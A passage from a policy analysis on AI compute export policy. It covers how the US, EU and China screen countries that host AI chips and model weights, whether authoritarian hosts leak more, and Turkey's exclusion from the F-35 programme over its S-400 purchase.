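China also screens the countries that receive its technology. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls for Dual-Use Items* (2024) allows the commerce ministry to grade destination countries by risk. The ministry can consider national security and national interests, treaty commitments, UN resolutions and "other factors that need to be considered", which is an open-ended category. It can also ban exports to a particular country with approval from higher authorities, and suspend a licence if circumstances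 change.

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a separate catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the proposal would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and require a licence for some AI chip designs. The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

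The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce ministry's announcement of the draft, immediately required exporters of the listed technologies to register each recipient, the destination country and the intended use. It also required them to register if a foreign owner takes control of the technology.

The commerce ministry says the draft is not aimed at any particular country. But it also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, according to Xie and Huang's (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Membership would therefore work rather like a favourable American Country Group, with a diplomatic choice replacing evidence that the country can protect what it receives.

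The draft's controls also depend heavily on who runs the system. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), they would cover installing a restricted model at a site abroad, but a Chinese company that used its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. BIS's November exemption similarly favours companies with an American parent, so both governments seem to trust their own companies more than they trust the host country.

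China would let companies offer foreigners access to a restricted model over the internet, since the model itself stays where it is, but the US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic restricted that kind of access.

### Proposals for AI

The simplest proposal for AI is to keep leading systems among close allies. A December 2024 article from the Carnegie Endowment calls this strategy "control" and compares it with two others without choosing one. Supporters of control would share the most advanced systems with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, with treaty allies such as Japan and South Korea, and perhaps with other advanced democracies. They would leave out India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE, which are less aligned with US interests, have stronger ties to US adversaries and have more transactional foreign policies.

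There is some evidence for the danger. In 2014 and 2015 Saudi agents stole information from inside Twitter, and they would find it easier to do the same at a data centre in their own country. Chinese intelligence can also work more easily in the Gulf than in most allied countries, and Gulf governments have less practice at catching insiders. A host might even seize a data centre, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, if its leaders thought a breakthrough was close.

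People who favour "diffusion", the rapid export of American AI, reply that excluded countries will buy from China. The article found this unlikely in the short run, because in 2024 China could not make enough advanced chips even for itself. The deeper disagreement is about how soon AI will transform the balance of power. A short American lead could be worth a great deal of lost trade if that is about to happen, but it matters less than having customers all over the world if AI spreads slowly through the economy, as electricity did.

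However, "close ally" status is a crude test of leakage risk. It groups India with the UAE regardless of how each enforces export controls, and a country can't gain access by improving its enforcement.

Supporters of the remaining approach, "leverage", would trade chips for concessions. Some want only concessions related to AI, such as registers of chips and checks on customers. Others would also ask for votes at the UN or the use of military bases. Access to a base may be valuable, but it doesn't reduce the risk of leaks, such as a Malaysian trading company shipping servers to Shenzhen.

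Dent and Rumley (2024), in *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, a paper from the Washington Institute, a think tank on the Middle East, set out four options for chip exports to the Gulf:

- remove the controls;
- require a licence but normally grant it;
- require a licence and normally refuse it unless the country meets specific safeguards;
- ban exports of advanced chips.

Dent and Rumley prefer that Washington refuse a licence unless the safeguards are in place. That was stricter than BIS's policy at the time, which presumed approval for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. They write that the right choice depends mainly on how receptive the country is to American concerns and how confident Washington is that it can protect the technology. These criteria are very close to the Pentagon's test of intent and capability, but Dent and Rumley would also use access to chips to change the host's relationship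 with China. For example, they would consider requiring the host to screen Chinese investment in sensitive industries. They concede that some Gulf governments would resent such demands and might look for another supplier.

In August 2026, Brookings began a project to establish which assets and kinds of computing can go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather than to divide countries into safe and unsafe ones. For each case, Brookings plans to examine the host's laws, its strategic alignment, its ability to provide security, and the ownership and control of the site, then work out which weaknesses technical, contractual or diplomatic measures could fix. This is the most complete set of questions anyone has published for AI hosting, but so far it has no thresholds or weights. Brookings has promised a framework within nine months, which should be around May 2027. The project receives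 funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres abroad.

### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program would be the obvious place for any written US criteria for choosing AI partners. President Trump ordered its creation in July 2025 to promote packages of American chips, models and software overseas. Companies whose packages win approval can get government financing, diplomatic help and faster export licensing.

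The criteria in the Commerce Department's notice of 1 April 2026, which put the programme into effect, are for judging packages rather than partner governments. Officials consider whether a proposal meets the programme's requirements and advances its goals, as well as the proposal's national security implications and cybersecurity standards. None of these factors is decisive, and the notice sets no scoring formula. A package can target any foreign market where approval "would advance the national interest". *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, a critical essay on the notice, points out that the notice uses "national interest" for four different decisions and never defines it. The notice also names no priority countries and leaves companies to explain why their chosen markets matter to the United States.

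The notice favours markets where American involvement could influence whether a country chooses American or Chinese technology. The essay proposes turning this into a published list of priorities, based on measures such as Chinese lending and the spread of Chinese telecoms equipment. That may be a sensible way to compete for customers, but it conflicts with a test for leakage. A country with a lot of Huawei equipment would move up the list for export promotion, even though an official worried about leaks would see that equipment as a reason for caution.

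This conflict has already arisen. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, advised the Commerce Department to prioritize contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, but Brazil and Indonesia are both on BIS's November list of diversion risks. The two positions can be reconciled, because IFP also recommended American-operated cloud services for countries that are not close allies and basic security measures for any large export of computing power. Without conditions like these, one part of the Commerce Department could promote sales that another part was trying to restrict.

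### Six questions, and where the lists disagree

Most of what these lists cover fits under six questions, which make up the first six rows of the table. The last two rows show where the lists disagree.

| | US disclosure policy | EU and British Criterion Seven | EU 5G criteria | China's rules | Dent and Rumley | Brookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is hosted | Ceiling for each of eight categories | Risk of reverse engineering | Stricter for sensitive parts of a network | Prohibited, restricted or free | Best chips for the most trusted partners | Assets and type of computing |
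| Who could compel the operator | No | No | Laws, ownership, government links | Who runs the overseas site | No | Laws, ownership, control |
| Ties to the rival | Compatible aims | No, but Criterion Six covers alliances | Supplier's links to a foreign government | No rival named | Relationship with China | Strategic alignment |
| Enforcement so far | Security survey | Export controls and re-export record | Supplier's security practices | No | Ability to protect technology | Security capability |
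| Will alignment last | No | No | No | No | Continuous checks on compliance | Dependence on the host |
| Conditions and leverage | Security agreement and visits | Consent before re-export | Exclusion from sensitive parts | Licence can be suspended | Safeguards and replacement chips | Technical, contractual and diplomatic measures |
| Political system counts | No | No | Yes, through missing democratic checks | No | No | No |
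| Benefits weighed | Yes, as a separate condition | No | No | Within "national interests" | Yes | Yes |

The largest gap is that none of the official lists requires a forecast of how a country will be aligned in ten years. This matters more for a data centre that may run for more than a decade than for a single secret or shipment, which officials can judge on present conditions. Brookings comes closest to addressing this with its concern that investments will "harden into dependencies", but it is mainly worried about the host's power over the United States. The criteria need a separate question about whether the host might move towards China after the chips have arrived.

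The 5G criteria are almost the only ones that consider a country's political system. They address governments that can give a company a secret order without a court or parliament to stop it, but they don't treat dictatorship as a risk in itself. The American disclosure policy has no condition about democracy, so the United States can share military secrets with monarchies. Criterion Two of the EU's Common Position covers human rights, but its purpose is to prevent repression with European weapons, and a repressive government may still guard those weapons carefully.

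Benefits are harder to deal with, because no government would accept any risk of leakage without them. The American disclosure policy handles this well. The benefit must at least equal the value of the information. The recipient must also meet the security condition, however large the benefit, unless the committee grants an exception. The EU's Common Position is stricter. Governments may consider their own commercial interests, but those interests must not affect how they apply the eight criteria. For AI exports, it makes sense to estimate the risk of leakage before considering the investment on offer. Otherwise a host that promises enough money may look safer than it is.

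## Whether an authoritarian political system makes a host riskier

The official tests for partner governments mostly ignore whether a country is a democracy, but critics of the Gulf chip deals often treat it as the main concern. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warned in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that unlimited exports would leave the technology "at the whims of autocratic regimes". They may be right, but "autocratic" covers several separate dangers, some of which also exist in democracies.

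### What could go wrong in an autocracy

Suppose the host's intelligence service orders a data centre operator to copy a model's weights onto a drive. The operator can refuse and ask a judge to review the order if the country has independent courts, but a challenge will probably fail if the ruler appoints and dismisses the judges. The engineers are also easy to pressure if, as in the UAE, many of them are foreigners who need the state's permission to stay.

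The service may not need an order. If the person who wants the weights also chairs the company that holds them, he can ask for them as chairman, and no judge will see the request. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs G42, the country's main AI company. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, chairs Humain, the AI company owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund.

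Leaks of AI technology may be harder to discover in an autocracy, because employees risk prison if they report one and local newspapers are unlikely to print what they say. A ruler can also change policy without persuading a parliament, so a promise to keep Chinese customers out may last only as long as he wants it to.

These dangers matter most for model weights and for deliberate transfers to China, and much less for chip smuggling, which careful customs officers hinder more than a free press does.

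### The case for a coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the fullest case for building AI mainly among democracies. They want a loose network rather than a formal organisation, whose members, including Canada, Japan, the EU and India, would speed up one another's data centre investments, research AI safety together and agree on how to report incidents. They would still work with the Gulf states but not rely on them heavily.

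Part of the argument is that the Gulf countries might struggle to power the data centres the world needs, even if everyone trusted them. Together they generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 1,900 in India and 4,300 in the United States.

The political arguments are mostly about power. A government that hosts a lot of computing can tax it, regulate it and influence international rules on safety testing and military use. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to have that influence. They also fear that AI will remove old limits on dictators. Dictators have needed skilled workers, who might demand rights, and armies, which might turn on them. Automation would reduce the need for the workers, and AI surveillance would make dissent easier to suppress.

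They also expect more accidents under authoritarian governments. Their examples are the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the destruction of the Aral Sea, which they blame on centrally set targets, suppressed dissent and a reluctance to report bad news. They also argue that a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety.

The accident argument is strongest against governments that develop their own AI. If an American company runs its model in Abu Dhabi, engineers in the United States still make most of the safety decisions. But officials who would hide a fault in a reactor would probably also hide a theft of model weights, and the developer would lose its chance to respond.

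On leakage, the paper's main objection to the Gulf is the region's "uncomfortably close ties to the Chinese government". That objection concerns foreign policy and would apply equally to a democracy with the same ties. Someone could therefore accept the whole case for a democratic coalition, as a way to limit repression and share power, without believing that autocracies leak more.

Washington's own AI coalition includes non-democracies. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that the UAE and Qatar, along with Israel, signed an American-led declaration in November on protecting AI supply chains. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025. The signatories agreed on a "common understanding" of which technologies need safeguarding, and the declaration proposes five working groups. It is useful evidence of whom Washington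 wants as partners, but little evidence of whether they can guard a data centre.

### Fast promises and democratic leaks

A centralised state can carry out a promise quickly. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies under American pressure, while most EU governments were slow to act against Huawei. But the ruler of such a state can also readmit a banned supplier by decree. It can also be hard to tell whether a company has really cut its ties to China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found it revealing that Beijing, which usually protests when a country drops Chinese technology, did not do so over G42.

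Singapore, which one party has governed since 1959, is a better example of a tightly run state enforcing the rules, because it did so in open court. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about where the equipment would end up.

Open economies have served as diversion routes. BIS's November list of diversion risks includes Brazil and Indonesia, both electoral democracies, but no absolute monarchies. The absence of monarchies is weaker evidence than it appears, because Saudi Arabia already needed licences for other reasons and BIS had no need to add it. Still, several of the alleged smuggling schemes prosecutors have described began with businesses in California.

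An older case shows that democracy can help by making a leak harder to hide and easier to punish, even when it does not prevent one. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the Soviet Union with milling machines and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers. Japan and Norway were both democracies and American allies. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to the Western export control committee in Paris, but Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials. After the sale became public in 1987, Japanese police arrested two executives and the government tightened its export law.

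The record of known cases is also hard to use, because whistleblowers, reporters and prosecutors may expose a larger share of the leaks in democracies. A simple count would then make democracies look worse than they are. Nobody seems to have a count of AI leaks by political system that corrects for this.

Elections can also make a host's policy harder to predict. Between 2003 and 2008, 51 leaders governed democracies with troops in Iraq, and 18 of them announced that they would withdraw their troops unilaterally. In 2016 the Philippines, an American treaty ally, elected Rodrigo Duterte, who went to Beijing that year and announced his "separation" from the United States. His successor moved back towards Washington. A host with a strong parliament and free courts could still elect a government that wants Chinese data centre customers.

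### Laws that compel access

Democracies can also force companies to hand over information. India's Information Technology Act lets a senior official, without a judge's approval, order the interception or decryption of information on any computer. Anyone who refuses to help can face up to seven years in prison. A 2018 Australian law lets the authorities order technology companies to help investigators, and an employee who reveals an order to help may be committing a crime.

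Legislators wrote these laws mainly with messages and phone records in mind, and it is unsettled how far each would apply to model weights. India's law covers information "stored in any computer resource", which seems broad enough to include them.

The political system makes more difference to what happens after a government orders a company to provide access to data. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. The Washington Post revealed the order within weeks. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users and challenged the order before a tribunal, which refused to keep even the basic facts of the case secret. American politicians complained to the British government. A company that received a similar order in Abu Dhabi could still withdraw its service and ask the American government for help, but it could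 not expect help from a local newspaper or an independent tribunal.

Even when a friendly government obtains a copy of the weights lawfully, China has one more copy it could steal. In 2024 US agencies found that Chinese hackers, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies and copied some of the information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

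An operator can also limit what it is able to hand over. If the developer keeps the encryption keys abroad and gives local staff no access to unencrypted weights, a host's order to those staff achieves much less. This protection is incomplete because the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, and the host controls the building.

### Whether democracies keep their commitments

Political scientists have spent decades testing whether democracies are better at keeping their promises, mostly by studying military alliances. In *Democratic states and commitment in international relations* (1996), Gaubatz found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than those between non-democracies and those that paired a democracy with a non-democracy. He suggested that democratic values and institutions help governments sustain commitments even though voters change their minds. An American agreement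 with a Gulf monarchy is a mixed pair, so it does not belong to the group that lasted longer.

Because an alliance can go untested for decades, Leeds, in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), studied whether allies kept their commitments when war broke out. They did about 75 percent of the time. Non-democracies broke their commitments more often, but so did major powers, which can better withstand the consequences, and countries whose circumstances had changed since they made the commitment.

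Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, drew the opposite conclusion about democracies. An alliance is easy to maintain in peacetime, when few voters think about it. In a war the public bears the burden, and a majority may not want to fight for a commitment that earlier leaders made. Democratic alliances could therefore last longer and still fail more often when an ally called for help. Their analysis of wartime interventions supported this.

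Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between two countries from 1919 to 2001. They found that when power passed to a leader with different domestic supporters, non-democracies became more likely to end an alliance early, while in democracies the change had no effect. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended this work to foreign policy more generally, arguing that democratic rules give a new leader less opportunity and less incentive to change course.

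This finding is the best evidence for the fear that one person can reverse an autocracy's policy, but the danger it identifies comes when a different group takes power. The same families have ruled Abu Dhabi and Riyadh for generations, so the finding gives less reason to expect a reversal while they and their supporters remain in charge.

*Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences* (Nieman and Gibler, 2023) is the most serious challenge to the idea that democracies are more reliable allies. Democracies cluster in peaceful regions, where allies seldom have to fight for one another and so have fewer chances to break their word. Peace may also make democracy more likely, because a country without a threatening neighbour has less need for a large army and a concentrated government. Nieman and Gibler modelled political system and regional danger together, using alliances that ended between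 1920 and 2001. They found that democracies were no more reliable than other governments after accounting for regional danger. They also point out that shared democratic institutions did not stop France from abandoning Czechoslovakia in 1938.

If this finding is right, the Gulf's dangerous neighbourhood is a better reason for caution than its monarchies. But it may not carry over to chips. A threat from Iran might make the UAE less willing to fight for an ally but more anxious to keep American protection, and so more careful with American technology.

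Even the rate at which countries keep their alliance commitments is uncertain. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found that countries had honoured their commitments only 50 percent of the time. The rate fell from 66 percent before 1945 to 22 percent afterwards. Such results depend heavily on how researchers decide what a treaty required and which wars triggered it.

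A bigger problem with applying this research to leakage is that a leak may go unnoticed. An ally that stays out of a war does so in public, and other governments can hold it against the country for years, but a host that copies model weights may never face such consequences. If democracies keep promises because their leaders fear being seen to break them, their advantage over autocracies depends on breaches being noticed. The alliance research is a reason to expect sudden changes after a new group takes over an autocracy, but it doesn't support a general rule that autocracies leak.

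### Safeguards without democracy

Some analysts think the United States can write the protections it needs into its deals with autocracies. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that the Gulf partnerships could even project democratic values by building transparency and accountability into the infrastructure. Chavez also warns that without effective governance and continued American leverage, the projects could become American in name only.

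Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 is his most developed example. The US and Emirati governments had a say in it, but only the two companies are parties. They agreed to follow US export law, guard against diversion, and have a joint committee check compliance every quarter. G42 also agreed to screen customers and exclude Chinese ones. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in the Emirati courts.

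This replaces some of what an independent local court would provide, although the companies have not published the text. Arbitration works well for disputes over money, but it is slow and can't recover stolen weights or bind an Emirati intelligence service that never signed the contract.

The agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's buildings. As of October 2025, Chavez had found no equivalent agreement for the Saudi projects or for Stargate UAE, the much larger campus planned with OpenAI and other American companies. Humain was expected to own and operate everything at the sites it was building with Nvidia's chips. Two projects under absolute monarchies can therefore carry very different risks, and classifying them only by political system would hide that difference.

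The hope that values will spread along with the equipment is less well supported. A contract can require G42 to check its customers, but that gives the Emirati government no particular reason to tolerate journalists or independent judges. To address the risk of leaks, it may be enough that outsiders can check what the company does. In the Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America’s Next AI Security Test*, Elizabeth Dent argues that diplomatic assurances cannot settle the doubts about G42, and that its ownership, operations and partnerships need independent verification.

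Washington also has to keep insisting on the conditions. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that when BIS promoted the UAE in July 2026, it gave up security conditions it had attached to earlier chip licences, with no visible Emirati concessions on China or Russia. The elected US government loosened these safeguards, then tightened some of them four months later with the November rule, which restricts Chinese customers' remote access.

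### What the word "authoritarian" adds

The risk of theft and forced access probably depends most on who owns the company running the system. If Microsoft runs it, an Emirati official who wants the weights has to get past a company with its own lawyers and a head office in the United States, or recruit someone on its staff. If a state company runs it, the official may be able to ask a colleague for them. Legal recourse also matters, but mainly when the operator is independent enough to use it, since a state-owned company is unlikely to sue its owner even where the courts are good.

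Transparency affects whether anyone discovers a leak, and a country can hold elections without being very transparent. Reporters Without Borders ranked India 151st of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025, not far above Saudi Arabia at 162nd, while Malaysia was 88th. Foreign inspectors and logs kept outside the country can partly compensate for a weak press, provided the host lets the inspectors in.

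Once officials know these things about a site, knowing that the host is authoritarian adds little to their estimate of the risk of smuggling by private traders. It still helps them judge how long the protections might last. A ruler who allowed London arbitration and American inspectors can cancel the inspectors' visas at any time. An elected government can break its commitments too, but a parliament or a court may slow it down, which gives the operator time to delete the weights and cut off access. In an autocracy, it makes sense to insist that the operator be able to do both from abroad within hours.

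The political system also matters when the ruler wants to help China, for example by training a model and sending it to Beijing. If a state company owns the chips and the model, nobody inside the country is likely to stop him. But his reasons would come from his relationship with China, and many autocrats don't want to give a valuable model away.

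## How to weigh a partner's security ties with a rival

To judge whether a government has reasons to help China, officials usually look at how much the country trades with China, whose weapons it buys and whose officers visit. Such lists tend to combine ties that open a route for leakage, whatever the host government wants, with ties that matter mainly as clues to what it intends. If a Chinese company maintains the network that serves a data centre, for example, Chinese intelligence may have a way in even if the host is loyal to Washington. Engineers or lawyers can often close such a route. A tie is useful as a clue to intentions only if governments that leak have it much more often than governments that don't.

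### Six kinds of tie

This section lists ties from ordinary commerce to foreign troops, roughly in order of how close each brings the rival's officials to the host's secrets.

| Tie | Route of leakage | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and investment | Cover for smuggled servers; a shareholder who can ask for information; threats to withdraw business | Customs records, company registers, loan agreements |
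| Telecoms equipment | A supplier's maintenance access, which spies could use to enter connected networks | Purchase contracts, equipment inventories, logs of remote maintenance |
| Arms purchases | Foreign technicians and sensors on the host's bases; dependence on spare parts | Deliveries, satellite photographs, technicians' visas |
| Joint exercises and training | Personal contacts, recruitment, talk about American equipment | Announcements, port calls, lists of course graduates |
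| Intelligence cooperation | One agency hands the other what it holds, including a copy of model weights | Liaison offices, deportations at the rival's request, intercepted messages, defectors |
| Military presence | Listening posts near cables or data centres; pressure on a host that relies on the troops | Satellite photographs, ship tracking, leases, inspections of the site |

This order suits model weights better than chips. People who smuggle chips inside servers need freight forwarders, bank accounts and a buyer in Shenzhen. They can find all of these through ordinary trade, and a Chinese naval base would not help them.

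The public record is also thinnest on the ties that most endanger model weights. *Visualizing China's Military Diplomacy*, by Nelson, Kuhlman and Saunders, describes a US National Defense University database of the Chinese military's high-level visits, exercises and port calls since 2002. Nobody publishes a similar list of what the host's intelligence service gives to China's, so an official working from open sources can learn almost nothing about the tie in the fifth row.

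A partner's military exercises and training with a rival are easy to count but hard to interpret. According to USCC's *China's Relations with Foreign Militaries* (2023), a report by a commission that advises Congress, the Chinese military uses exchanges to collect intelligence as well as to practise skills and win friends. The commission wanted the Pentagon to explain how it limits what China learns about American equipment and tactics through the armed forces of US partners. Information can leak this way because an officer can describe a system he has worked with. But attendance alone is poor evidence that a partner would leak, since the same report notes that Spain, a NATO member, has attended China's conference on training military pilots.

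### Turkey buys the S-400

Turkey is the clearest case of an American partner losing access to advanced technology because of a security tie with a rival, though the technology was a fighter aircraft rather than AI. Turkey joined the development of the F-35 stealth fighter in 2002 and planned to buy up to 100. Its companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's components, according to Newdick (2026), in *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*.

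In December 2017 Turkey signed a contract of about $2.5 billion for the S-400, a long-range Russian system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. The United States had offered its own Patriot system several times, and the State Department approved a sale in 2018. That deal collapsed because Turkey wanted more of the technology than the United States would share, as Chatham House's *Turkey’s S-400 saga shows the hard realities of defence procurement* (2026) recounts.

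CSIS's *Coup-proofing?* (2019) suggests another motive. During the attempted coup of July 2016, Turkish pilots in American-made F-16s bombed the parliament and threatened President Erdoğan's plane. He may have wanted a system designed to shoot down those aircraft, as well as better relations with Vladimir Putin. If so, the purchase was much stronger evidence that he feared his own air force and distrusted Washington than that he wanted to give American secrets to Russia.

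### The technical fear

A stealth aircraft reflects little radar energy, and the amount varies with the angle and the radar's frequency. According to CSIS, pilots usually fly the F-35 with an exaggerated radar signature so that observers can't measure the real one. If Turkey flew F-35s in stealth mode near its own S-400s, the radars could collect the real signature. Turkish flight records would show where each aircraft had been, making even faint echoes easier to identify. CSIS expected the results to reach Russia almost immediately and to weaken F-35s around the world.

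Russian staff were the most likely channel for a leak. Defense One's *Why the S-400 and the F-35 Can’t Get Along* (2019) quotes David Stupples, a radar specialist in London, who pointed out that the S-400 purchase came with five years of Russian technical support. He also worried that if the S-400 were connected to NATO's air defence network, Russian technicians could attack the systems that tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, or get into the F-35's maintenance software, which links it to other countries' fleets.

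Michael Kofman, a Russia analyst, doubted in the same article that Turkey would ever put Russian technicians on an F-35 base. He added that Russia was taking a similar risk, because American intelligence could examine an S-400 in a NATO country, but Moscow didn't seem worried. Russia was selling a slightly different export version. Israeli F-35s had also operated near Russian S-400s in Syria.

The Israeli example is weaker than it looks, because occasional flights give a radar far fewer measurements than years of training flights from nearby bases would. Kofman's point about the technicians is better, but the radars could collect data from a distance without them. Nobody outside government could say how much Russia would have learned. But Washington could justify acting even without thinking the worst outcome was likely, because a leak would have harmed every air force that flies the F-35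 and no one could have reversed it.

### Removal and sanctions

The first S-400 parts arrived in Turkey on 12 July 2019. Five days later Washington removed Turkey from the F-35 programme, a decision Turkey's foreign ministry called unfair, AFP reported. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Turkey's Decision* (2019) called the S-400 a "Russian intelligence collection platform" and Turkey a "longstanding and trusted partner". These descriptions are compatible because the American objection was to a route by which Russia could collect intelligence, and that route would have existed even if every Turkish official had been loyal to NATO.

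In December 2019 Congress banned F-35 transfers to Turkey by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026) sets out what the administration must certify before it can waive the ban:

- Turkey no longer possesses the S-400;
- it has given credible assurances that it will not acquire the system again;
- it has not acquired other Russian defence equipment that would make it easier to compromise the F-35.

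A year later the United States sanctioned Turkey's state arms procurement agency under a 2017 law against large deals with Russia's defence industry. In *The United States Sanctions Turkey*, Pompeo (2020) announced a ban on US export licences for the agency and a freeze on the assets of the agency's president and other officers. According to a legal note on JD Supra, this was the first use of these sanctions against a NATO country. The Congressional Research Service cites a Turkish official's reported estimate that the sanctions have obstructed about $20 billion of spare parts for Turkey's F-16s.

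Turkey got little from the missiles in return. It tested the system's radars in 2019 and fired missiles in a test in October 2020, though Chatham House writes that it never switched the system on. But Turkey couldn't connect the missiles to NATO's radars and has kept them in storage.

### Where the dispute stands

President Trump has been trying to end the dispute with Turkey for most of 2026. In July, at a NATO summit in Ankara, he promised to lift the sanctions on Turkey and said he would consider selling it F-35s (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). In October his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, repeated that Turkey had to meet the legal conditions before any sale (Manuel, 2026, *US Reaffirms Conditions for Turkey’s F-35 Jet Transfer*). On 1 December Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" its Russian S-400 missiles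 and would get F-35s (Holland and Pamuk, 2026, *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*).

Turkey still has nowhere to send the missiles. The original contract requires Russia's consent to pass them on, and Moscow has some reason to refuse, because Turkey can't get the F-35 while it keeps them. In July, Turkish media named the UAE and Qatar as possible buyers. Saudi Arabia also came up, but Newdick reports that Greece's defence minister said his Saudi counterpart had dismissed the idea. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants to verify a transfer before any F-35 sale, and the State Department told Newdick that its position had not changed. Hürriyet Daily News' *Defense officials* reported that Turkish officials were still negotiating over the sanctions two days after Trump's announcement.

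Some opponents would not be satisfied even if the missiles left. *After Ankara, Lifting CAATSA Doesn’t Unlock the F-35 for Turkey*, from JINSA, a Washington group that promotes US-Israeli security cooperation, calls the S-400 "merely the legal trigger" for excluding Turkey and argues that many other reasons would remain. This differs from the objection in the 2019 White House statement. Inspectors can confirm that Turkey has removed a radar, but Turkey can't easily prove that its president has become trustworthy. A government that objects to a host's ties should decide whether it wants equipment removed or evidence that the host's leaders can be trusted. Otherwise, the host may give up something expensive and gain nothing.

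The Turkish case also shows how much the risk depends on the technology. After the purchase, BIS kept Turkey in A:5, its most favoured Country Group, so an ordinary Turkish company could import advanced AI chips without a licence even though Congress had banned F-35 transfers to Turkey. The two policies can be consistent, because an S-400 radar can measure an aircraft's signature but can't collect anything useful from a data centre. The Russian technicians might try to recruit someone who works there, but Russian intelligence could do that from its embassy even without the S-400 sale.

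### Why common ties are weak evidence

Suppose that 1,000 countries could host American chips and that 100 of them would leak advanced AI to China. These numbers are invented. Officials know about two kinds of ties to China, a common one such as heavy trade and a rare one such as a secret agreement between the country's intelligence service and China's.

| | Common tie | Rare tie |
|---|---|---|
| Leakers that have it | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
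| Other hosts that have it | 540 of 900 | 27 of 900 |
| Chance that a host with the tie would leak | 90 in 630, about 14 percent | 30 in 57, about 53 percent |
| Chance that a host without the tie would leak | 10 in 370, about 3 percent | 70 in 943, about 7 percent |

Almost every leaker has the common tie, which is why it comes up in so many accounts of countries that leaked. But most harmless hosts have it too, so finding it raises the estimated chance of a leak only from 10 percent to about 14 percent. Only 30 of the 100 leakers have the rare tie, but finding it raises the estimate to about 53 percent because so few harmless hosts have it.

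Officials multiply the original odds of a leak by the ratio of how often leakers have the tie to how often other hosts do. That ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, for the common tie and 30/3, or 10, for the rare one. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9, so the rare tie raises the odds to 10 to 9, or about 53 percent.

As the bottom row shows, a host without the rare tie is only slightly safer than average, so an intelligence report that finds no such tie shouldn't reassure anyone much. A host without the common tie is safer still, but few hosts lack it.

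A long list of common ties can also mislead. Three ties, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise the estimate to about 27 percent if having one made a host no more likely to have the others, among both leakers and harmless hosts. But a country that trades a lot with China will probably also have Chinese telecoms equipment and send officers to Chinese courses. If one relationship explains all three ties, an analyst who treats them as separate warnings counts the same fact three times, and the right figure may be close to 14 percent.

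The estimate also depends on the starting figure. If only 1 percent of hosts would leak, finding the rare tie would raise the estimate to about 9 percent, not 53. Nobody seems to have measured any of these rates for real AI hosts, so officials can't simply put a country's ties into the formula. But for each tie, they can ask how many countries that have never leaked anything also have it.

Whether a low estimate is acceptable also depends on what the partner would receive. A 14 percent chance of leakage might be tolerable for a few thousand older chips but far too high for the weights of an unreleased model.

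### When nearly everyone has ties

Critics of this kind of test point out that almost every state trades with China. China is the largest trading partner of more than a hundred countries, including the American allies Japan, South Korea and Australia. A rule against hosts with large Chinese trade would leave the United States with hardly anywhere to build.

Excluding countries that buy arms from a rival would rule out fewer countries, but still many. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, a fact sheet by George, Djokic and colleagues (2026) from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, counts 162 states that imported major arms between 2021 and 2025. China supplied 47 of them and Russia supplied 30, including India, which is in A:5. The share of a country's arms imports that comes from a rival is more informative than whether it buys any. China provided 80 percent of Pakistan's imported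 arms, 61 percent of Serbia's and 49 percent of Thailand's. A country that dependent on China would have trouble replacing its supplier quickly if Beijing asked for a favour.

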